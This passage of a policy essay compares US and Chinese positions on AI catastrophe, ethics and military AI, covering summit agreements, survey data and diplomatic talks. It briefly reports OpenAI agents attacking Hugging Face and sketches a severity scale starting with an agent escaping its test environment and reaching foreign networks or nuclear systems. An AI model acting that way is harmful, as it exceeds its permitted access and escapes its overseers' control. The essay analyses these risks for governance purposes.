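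The understanding is a useful signal but a weak commitment. The leaders did not put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's reported words about human control are consistent with Bessent's account, but they are about AI in general, not weapons.

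Trump's own remarks were hard to reconcile. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" while Xi called for human control, a contrast highlighted in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a reposted Epoch Times article. He may mean that he would accept similar national rules in both countries but no international body, though he has not explained it that way.

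It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the dialogue. VOA's report on Shenzhen describes the understanding the leaders reached, but mentions no separate session where officials compared testing methods or agreed on the incident threshold. The leaders' talk may have replaced the November round, or officials may have met without publicity.

The wider meetings added little. On 19 November the APEC leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). China had promoted AI regulation as a theme while it chaired APEC that year, but ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of it. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* (2026) quotes a passage encouraging members to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious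 use of "digital and emerging technologies". The members also stressed data protection and privacy, but wrote nothing about AI catastrophe.

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a separate declaration the same day. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

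### The risks side by side

The binding agreements most relevant to AI catastrophe concern weapons and predate frontier AI. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and possessing biological weapons but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a company's chatbot gave terrorists expert help with a nerve agent, a government that had done nothing to prevent it would struggle to show that it took these duties seriously.

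The clearest statement on AI itself came from Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024, when, according to both governments, they affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first six rows of the table show where governments agree, at least in words, and the last five show where they disagree.

| Risk | Main text or statement | Date | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
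| AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi's affirmation in Lima | November 2024 | Political, with no means of checking |
| AI acting alone in major military actions | Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen | November 2026 | Oral, as Bessent reported it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The two weapons conventions | 1972 and 1993 | Legally binding, but silent on AI |
| Non-state actors with weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1540 | April 2004 | Legally binding on all states, but silent on AI |
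| Loss of control | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political, with no specific duties |
| AI incidents that cross borders | US-China channel | September 2026 | Political, with no published threshold |
| Autonomous weapons | UN General Assembly resolution | December 2024 | Not binding; China abstained and Russia voted against |
| States' own cyber operations | UN norms on responsible state behaviour | 2015 | Voluntary |
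| Open model weights | No joint US-China text | – | – |
| The pace of AI development | No joint US-China text | – | – |
| AI-aided concentration of power | No joint US-China text | – | – |

No text in the table places an AI-specific legal duty on both China and the United States. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but China has not signed it. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

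### Weapons that governments want to keep

In December 2024, the General Assembly called for little more than further talks on autonomous weapons, in a resolution that passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favor, although it has long opposed a new treaty.

China says it favours a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines "unacceptable" very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats listed five features of such a weapon. It is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own but has an off switch would not meet this definition. China could therefore support the ban and still develop nearly every autonomous weapon it is likely to want.

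At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of principles, but China and the United States did not. In September the American defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd also reports that a senator had introduced two bills to preserve human judgment in warfare, but Congress had not passed them. The Shenzhen understanding allows all of this if "major" is read as setting a high enough threshold.

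Cyber operations follow a similar pattern. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. Washington and Beijing have since accused each other of serious intrusions. Spies also benefit from keeping the line between spying and sabotage unclear, because a hidden program that collects information from a power station could later help shut it down. AI would make such operations cheaper, so a state would lose more by accepting a strict rule as AI becomes more useful to its hackers.

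### Open models, pace and power

The dispute over open model weights is largely about whose models are dangerous. Several of China's best developers publish their models' weights, and the American government's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models. Neither government has proposed a joint limit. But in November Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese. This cannot be right, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Bessent himself had blamed OpenAI's management for it in September. A rule against powerful open models would restrain terrorists everywhere, but much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies, and a Chinese official who had heard Bessent might well suspect that this was its purpose.

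Neither Washington nor Beijing offers to slow its own developers down. Bessent said American laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", and in November he said that the United States "must stay ahead". Washington's chip rules are meant to slow AI development in China, and Beijing opposes them. In the two-state example, each state would be glad if the other held back, so willingness to restrain a rival is not evidence of a shared interest in restraint.

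Concentration of power means different things in Beijing and Washington. Beijing's 2023 initiative criticized technological monopolies, meaning mainly the dominance of a few foreign countries. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", which treats such dominance as the goal. Neither position addresses the fear that AI will help rulers escape their own citizens' control. The three presidents did agree in Shenzhen to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," remarked Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think-tank.

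### Red lines or graded responses

Some of these disputes are more about the form of a rule than its subject. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think-tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, argues for graded responses instead of fixed red lines. A government with a fixed line does nothing until somebody crosses it, and then has to react strongly or look weak. With graded responses, it reacts a little to a small incident and more to a large one.

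Nuclear regulators grade accidents on an international scale from 1 to 7. A similar scale for AI might begin with an agent that leaves its test environment but harms nobody, which its developer would report domestically. Entering a foreign network would rank one grade higher, and the government would use the incident channel. If the agent disabled a hospital, the United States and China would share technical data, and if it reached a nuclear command system, their presidents would talk at once. Because each step is modest, a government could report an incident without admitting to something unforgivable. The two countries would also not have to agree on a single decisive threshold.

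A severity scale is weak because the country responsible for an incident has a reason to grade it low. In March 2011 Japanese officials first rated the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant at level 4, and they raised it to level 7 only a month later. The low first rating may have been due more to a lack of information than to dishonesty, but an AI incident could spread much faster than radiation while officials discussed its grade.

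Graded responses also work only if people can still respond. They suit break-ins and leaks, where people can learn from one case how to handle the next. A fixed prohibition is better for an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons, or one that could not be recovered after it escaped, because people may not get a second chance. The two forms can coexist, and governments already seem to be moving toward using both, with a flat statement on nuclear weapons and a channel for lesser incidents.

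### Do governments agree only when it is cheap?

The agreed risks in the table often come from outsiders who threaten governments, such as terrorists. The disputed ones mostly involve things that governments or their companies want to do themselves. This suggests that governments agree most easily when the agreement restrains somebody else and they give up little themselves. These are two separate explanations, however, and some cases fit only one of them.

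Both signatories accepted the Lima statement even though it restrains only them. It required them to give up almost nothing, because no president is eager to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is aimed at criminals, yet it proved more divisive. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, but the United States was not among the 72 states that signed it in Hanoi the following October. Human rights groups and technology companies had warned that governments could use its rules on sharing electronic evidence to pursue dissidents. Governments agreed on the need to fight cybercrime, but the means of fighting it raised a dispute over values, as reading users' conversations to counter dangerous chatbots would.

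How much an agreement requires of governments therefore explains the record better than whom it restrains. It also offers a rival to the common-ground argument: governments sign vague texts about catastrophe because these require little of them, and they sign vague texts about privacy, as in Shenzhen, for the same reason. If so, the subject of an agreement matters less than how much it requires.

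The explanation risks being circular, because if we assume an agreement requires little sacrifice whenever governments accept it, no case could count against it. We need to estimate the sacrifice from other evidence, such as military plans and budgets. By that standard, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a difficult case. Its members gave up a class of weapons they already had and let foreign inspectors into their factories, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023, after decades of expensive work. The best reply is that nerve gas had little military value to countries with nuclear weapons and modern air forces, so giving it up did little to weaken their security, even though it was expensive.

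Washington and Beijing would give up little by keeping dangerous biological advice out of public chatbots, but far more by agreeing to forgo a military system or delay a leading model. If they ever define "major military actions" narrowly enough to rule out a weapon that one of them is building, that would be much stronger evidence of common ground than anything they have signed so far.

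## Is AI ethics really more contested than AI safety?

A long list of signatures is weak evidence of agreement if governments sign whatever demands little of them. This matters for the claim that states disagree less about preventing catastrophe than about AI ethics, because signature counts suggest the opposite. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, although the British government had chosen whom to invite.

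People who compare AI ethics with AI safety also tend to set a specific ethical dispute, such as what a chatbot may say about Taiwan, against a general fear, such as an engineered epidemic. A fairer test compares ethical principles with general warnings about catastrophe, and ethical rules with safety rules.

### Principles that nearly everyone accepts

UNESCO's Recommendation has ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It says that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and that people should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to AI systems. China adopted this text while running one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. Its officials could argue that the cameras protect public safety and are not the kind of mass surveillance the text rules out. The Recommendation is not binding,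 so nobody can require them to defend that reading.

The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again, saying the agency promoted divisive social causes. But China co-sponsored a broad American-led UN General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI in 2024, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*.

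Companies and universities write similar AI ethics principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines in 2019. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, but no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. The researchers read only documents in European languages, so their study is poor evidence about China.

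In a larger review in 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 recurring principles in 200 documents from 37 countries. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in about four-fifths of the documents. A group of principles that included reliability and safety came second, just ahead of fairness. Many organizations that write about AI ethics evidently regard safety as part of it.

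Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, nearly reverses the claim that AI ethics is more contested than AI safety. Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, finds the same themes recurring in a database of over 100 frameworks from many cultures, though he relies on interpretation and doesn't count how often each theme appears. He argues that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is instead particular to certain cultures. In his account, Confucian, Islamic, African and Indigenous American traditions often treat the arrival of a powerful being as a moral test or a renewal rather than a threat to existence.

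One of Younas's examples, the Dajjal of Islamic tradition, is awkward for his argument, because the Dajjal is a deceiver whose coming brings a terrible trial, and Muslims pray for protection from him. But Younas may well be right that the stories people grow up with affect how believable they find an AI takeover. His argument doesn't apply to the danger of an engineered virus, because nobody needs a story about new species to fear one.

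### What the principles leave open

Suppose a bank uses a program to mark loan applicants who are likely to default. In a poor district, 50 of 100 applicants would default, and in a rich district, 20 of 100 would. In both districts, the program marks 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it marks would default.

The program therefore marks 50 people in the poor district, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the rich district, 4 of them wrongly. A mark is correct 80 per cent of the time in both districts. But the program turns away 10 of the 50 people in the poor district who would have repaid, or 20 per cent, compared with 4 of 80 in the rich district, or 5 per cent. Someone who would have repaid is four times as likely to be refused a loan in the poor district as in the rich one.

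The bank cannot equalize these error rates without giving up one of the other two equalities, unless the program predicts perfectly. A government that endorses "fairness" has not said which equality it wants. American computer scientists and lawyers have argued about this among themselves for years, so it is hardly a dispute between Chinese and American values.

General safety texts are no more precise. The Bletchley signatories did not say how many deaths make a harm "catastrophic", and the scientists at IDAIS relied on words such as "unduly" and "appropriate". Drafters write precise rules on any subject, including ethics, when they expect somebody to enforce them. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, the same time that New York's law allows for reporting an AI incident. Under American guidelines from 1978, if an employer hires half of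 the men who apply, federal agencies generally treat a rate below 40 per cent for women as evidence of discrimination.

One difference still supports the claim that AI ethics is more contested than AI safety. Nearly every recipe for a nerve agent belongs to what Hart called the core of settled cases, but people disagree about even ordinary cases of fairness, like the bank's. Loss of control lies somewhere between, since its gradual form is disputed.

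### American and Chinese documents side by side

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two countries' own texts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents included laws, technical standards, two draft Chinese AI laws by scholars, and companies' reports on their models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side tells its domestic audience. The study is therefore a useful check on summit texts, in which diplomats have reason to sound agreeable.

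The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed, using categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI laws. This produced 430 extracts, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers independently rated how far the countries overlapped on each topic and resolved disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there were also key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

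The table compares catastrophic risks with ethical ones. Siddiqui and colleagues rated all dangerous capabilities together as "moderate", so the last four rows rely on their comments about each capability.

| Topic | Overlap | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to users | Strong | Similar ideas of what users should know |
| Reliability | Strong | Similar definitions |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Both name ethnicity, sex and religion, but the context differs |
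| Privacy | Weak | Different understandings or emphases |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | "Quite strong" | Mentioned more often in American texts |
| Cyberattacks | Some common ground | Americans also fear that AI will strengthen adversaries |
| Mass persuasion | Limited | Concern is much more widespread in American texts |
| Autonomy, self-replication and evading control | Limited | Some Chinese concern, but far more American discussion |

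These results don't support a general claim that safety is less contested than ethics. Transparency, a standard topic in AI ethics, did better than any catastrophic risk, and loss of control did worse than bias. The claim does hold for some comparisons, such as weapons with privacy.

Even on weapons, the American and Chinese sides described the problem differently. American officials asked how much an AI system would add to what a terrorist could already learn from the internet. A Chinese state-affiliated institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but listed this under "content security", next to gambling and pornography. A model that only repeated a textbook could therefore fail the Chinese test, although California's law exempts such information.

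The two sides overlapped less on regulation than on risks. Both wanted to consult companies and experts and to use AI to make systems safer. They partly agreed on testing, audits and registration, but agreed little on liability or on which information companies should disclose. Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. The official definitions of catastrophe follow a similar pattern, with governments agreeing more readily on the harm than on who must prove what.

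The ratings need some caution. Of the 189 American extracts, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The weak result on privacy may partly reflect the choice of documents, which excluded China's Personal Information Protection Law because it is not specifically about AI. The result on loss of control is now out of date for China, whose September 2025 framework lists AI that escapes human control. Above all, the ratings measure whether two countries describe a topic in similar terms, and two governments can define reliability identically but still refuse to let each other's inspectors test for it.

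In *China is scared of AI*, written shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese policymakers worry mainly about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that make users dependent on them, and unrest that could topple the Party. Chinese companies think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far off, partly because they have less computing power, and policymakers seem to agree. But Chan sees signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, beginning with cyberattacks. In his account, the two sides disagree about loss of control mostly because they expect it at different times, and differences in values matter little.

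### Rules on what a chatbot may say

China's content rules are the clearest example of ethical conflict between the two governments. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

A technical standard of February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for this. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When examiners put 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. To stop companies from making their chatbots silent on everything political, the standard also allows the model to refuse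 no more than 5 per cent of a further set of questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes.

Few safety rules are as exact as this one, so vagueness doesn't explain why it is contested. American officials understand what it requires and would reject it at home. The Trump administration has its own views about what chatbots should say, and in July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. But the order applies only to government purchases, so a company that ignores it loses the government as a customer and can still sell its chatbot to everyone else.

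Political speech is not typical of AI ethics, however. The same article of the Chinese measures that bans subversive content also requires companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, and to respect people's privacy and reputation. An American civil rights lawyer would find most of these requirements familiar, so treating the ban as representative of AI ethics would overstate how much the two countries disagree.

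The conflict also does not always need to be resolved, since each country can keep its own rules for chatbots. It becomes a problem for cooperation on avoiding catastrophe when a single "safety" test covers both political answers and pathogens, because an American regulator could not tell from a pass on the Chinese test how the model had done on pathogens.

### Moral choices across countries

Official texts may hide or exaggerate differences between peoples. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the largest study of moral choices about AI. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. In one scene the car could kill either an elderly man crossing the road or a child in the other lane. The researchers varied the victims' age, sex, number and other features at random to estimate how much each affected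 people's choices. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The strongest preferences worldwide were to save humans before animals, more people before fewer, and the young before the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, roughly Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster, which included several Confucian and Islamic countries, had a weaker preference for the young. People from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. People in all three clusters leaned the same way on the three strongest preferences, so they differed mostly in how much weight they gave each feature.

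The experiment gives some support to the case for common ground. Participants disagreed about whom the car should hit, but presumably all of them would have preferred working brakes, and preventing a catastrophe is more like repairing the brakes than choosing whom to hit. However, the experiment did not ask how much anyone would pay for better brakes, and much of the dispute over AI safety is about how much to give up for it.

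The Moral Machine's volunteers were also disproportionately young, male and educated, and they had to choose a victim. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, and most chose that option for features such as age and sex. Part of the disagreement in the Moral Machine may therefore come from making people choose between victims they would rather treat equally.

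### What publics and researchers fear

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, borrowing much of their wording from American polls. Only 17 per cent of the students were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 44 per cent said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

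The gap looks large, but Americans also differ widely among themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two groups who saw the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard students did. Students at elite universities may be less worried about AI than other people, in which case Corvino and Li's results partly reflect whom they asked.

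| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,028 students in Beijing, 2024 | Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no |
| The same students | Will AI be developed safely without US-China cooperation? | 26% yes, 61% no |
| The same students | Pause large AI systems worldwide for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no |
| About 1,000 American adults, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 44% very or somewhat likely |
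| 1,001 American voters, 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% yes |

The students were less afraid of extinction than the Americans, yet most of them thought the two countries had to cooperate. Their agreement on cooperation therefore did not depend on sharing that fear.

People, like governments, also agree more readily to a principle than to a sacrifice. The Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing found that 91 per cent of its Chinese participants wanted every large model used in social services to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, but only about 33 per cent wanted any six-month pause in training large models. The question about the framework asked about ethics and safety together.

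AI researchers educated in Asia are, if anything, more worried than their Western colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median probability given for AI causing extinction or something similarly bad was 10 per cent among those who had graduated in Asia and 5 per cent among those who had graduated in North America and Europe. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, and "Asia" includes India and Japan as well as China. Still, the results don't support the idea that only the West fears AI catastrophe.

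A newer survey seems to contradict this one. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, followed by other misuse and misinformation, while 4.5 per cent named bias and 4 per cent named privacy. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that earlier surveys, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", treated researchers as forecasters and left no room for other concerns. AI Impacts, the organization behind the 2023 survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of its question produced similar answers.

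Both surveys can be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about criminals, whom she expects to use AI next year. The newer survey is evidence against the claim that experts rank extinction first, but the common-ground argument requires only that there are catastrophes people agree to prevent. Malicious use, the most common worry, includes some of them. Neither survey is strong evidence about China. The 2024 questionnaire was only in English, and about 300 researchers, 8 per cent of those who named a country, worked in China.

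Recent polls of the general public measure mood more than fear of catastrophe. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found that 83 per cent of people in China were excited about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of Chinese people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 9 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. But excitement doesn't rule out fear, since in India 79 per cent told Ipsos they were excited and 63 per cent said they were nervous.

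### Answering a survey under censorship

Corvino and Li did not ask the Chinese students in their study for names, but they paid them through their accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, so the students may have wondered who else would read their answers. Corvino and Li warn that the answers on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, which both matched the government's position, may be less reliable as a result.

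Political scientists can estimate how much people hide their opinions. In a list experiment, half the participants see three harmless statements and the other half see those three plus a sensitive one. Participants say only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China and reported in 2024 that support for the Communist Party was between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent when they asked directly.

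Their finding casts some doubt on a popular explanation of Chinese calm about AI. EuroZprávy.cz's *Proč se Čína, na rozdíl od USA, nebojí katastrofických scénářů*, a Czech summary of CNN's reporting, attributes the calm partly to trust in the state, citing a poll in which 86 per cent of Chinese people said they trusted their government, against 39 per cent of Americans. The true gap in trust is probably smaller. Chinese people have less reason to hide a fear of runaway AI, since Xi talks about keeping AI under human control. But censorship can affect their opinions as well as their answers, because it limits what they read. The same summary says that China has no public debates or academic appeals for a slowdown, so some people may be calm because they have never heard the case for alarm.

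Survey answers are more believable when the government would not welcome them. When Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the risks of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 27 per cent of first choices, ahead of existential risk and misinformation. In the other survey, AI researchers and the British public both placed the use of people's data without consent among their top three harms. The Chinese and American documents overlapped less on privacy than on any other risk, but Chinese and Western citizens may be closer on it than their governments are to each other.

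## Are the obstacles cultural or political?

Suppose Chinese and American leaders agreed completely on which AI catastrophes to prevent. Each government might promise not to train models with dangerous hacking skills, and both would be safer if both kept the promise. But a government that secretly trained such a model could use it to break into the other's networks. The other would struggle to find out, because a finished model is only a file, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

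Some people think the main obstacles to cooperation are political. In their view, states that share values about catastrophe can still fail to cooperate because they distrust each other, compete for advantage and cannot check each other's promises. In August 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, although neither country had changed its mind about the climate. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that governments cannot fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relations either.

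If politics is the main obstacle, cooperation should rise and fall with political events even when each country's culture stays much the same. The official talks on AI since 2024 allow a rough test of this.

### The Geneva talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, US officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of the most advanced systems. According to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), they did not expect a joint statement. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that they also ruled out joint research and said their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls on advanced chips that Washington had introduced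 in October 2022 and had since tightened.

But the American agenda went beyond technical issues. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that the Americans also planned to discuss the security risks of China's own civilian and military use of AI.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, though the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The diplomat in charge of China's relations with North America led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly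 as part of its relations with Washington and put AI safety second.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back.

Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) compares the statements that the two governments published separately the day after their talks. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese took "a stern stance" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but they announced no agreement.

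The officials therefore disagreed about a forecast (whether AI might escape control) and about chips. Neither dispute was about fairness, dignity or free speech. The American complaint about misuse may have involved values, but Washington did not say what misuse it meant. If it meant surveillance of minorities, the two sides were also arguing about ethics.

Even a promise that required almost no sacrifice was hard to reach. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons came in November 2024, after what CNAS (2026), an American defence think-tank, calls a year of "grinding diplomacy".

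### Why each side suspects a trap

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Suppose the largest American training run has used ten times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. If each country promises not to exceed its own present level, the Americans keep their tenfold lead. If both accept a common ceiling at the American level, Chinese companies can catch up while the Americans wait, but only if they can get enough chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent. A Chinese official could believe every American warning about runaway AI and still suspect that both proposals were designed to keep China behind.

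Americans have a similar suspicion of China. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing gets better terms by claiming to be behind. Officials in Washington now think China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era agreement on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue on AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

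Chinese complaints about chips have continued. Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, wrote in Townhall (2026) that his Chinese counterparts always raised their grievances in the same order. They began with export controls, went on to limits on renting foreign computing power and the blacklisting of companies, and only then asked to move from competition to managing risk.

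The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 must have strengthened their suspicion. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify the end users of their chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule but said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also in charge of the AI dialogue with China, so the same department offers to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety and helps to restrict China's access to chips. According to Global Times, two Chinese ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump three days after it came out. Suspicion evidently doesn't stop the two governments from talking, though it probably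 limits what they will sign.

### What changed in 2026

President Trump's administration at first had little interest in continuing the Geneva talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to take them up but found its view "far more laissez-faire". When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suggested cooperation on AI. According to CNAS, the leaders did not discuss the idea in depth, and no talks followed.

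In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Singer notes that Mythos and a rival model from OpenAI had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. The administration began to consider requiring government review of new models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. By mid-May American officials were also discussing an emergency channel with China, and after Trump visited Beijing that month the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue. This led to the September 2026 agreement on an incident channel.

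The meetings in South Korea and Beijing were less than seven months apart. American ideas about liberty and Chinese ideas about harmony can hardly have changed in that time. The evidence changed most. Before Mythos, officials who worried about AI had to rely on forecasts, but afterwards they could point to real flaws in software.

In Geneva the Americans had wanted to discuss runaway AI, but their focus had also changed. Bessent told CNBC that the new talks would be about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reports. By the reasoning in the two-state example, rivals have more to gain from cooperating against such actors than from agreeing to slow down.

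Chinese scientists had also begun to produce their own evidence. According to Singer, the Shanghai AI Lab had developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. A Chinese official who distrusted American warnings could therefore get similar warnings from a Chinese laboratory.

The two governments may still have been alarmed for different reasons. Washington feared that criminals would get a model like Mythos. Beijing may have feared this too, but it also knew that an American company had the model and Chinese organizations did not. Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think-tank access. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Seeing how far behind it was gave Beijing reasons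 to want talks besides a fear of catastrophe.

We can't credit the whole change to Mythos either. Trump and Xi were already trying to preserve a trade truce, and officials preparing a state visit look for something to announce. The change was also incomplete. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regarded AI as a winner-take-all race.

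The timing shows that cultural differences did not make cooperation impossible, but it doesn't rule out that they have an effect. A country's climate can explain why rain is rare there, but not why it rained on Tuesday rather than Monday. Culture might similarly make cooperation harder in general without determining when it happens.

### Disagreement within one country

Americans disagree about cooperation more than we would expect if national culture largely determined people's views on it. When Semafor asked senators about talks with China after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Republican James Lankford supported them, the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, and Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was very wary. According to Reuters, Bessent also spoke of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down.

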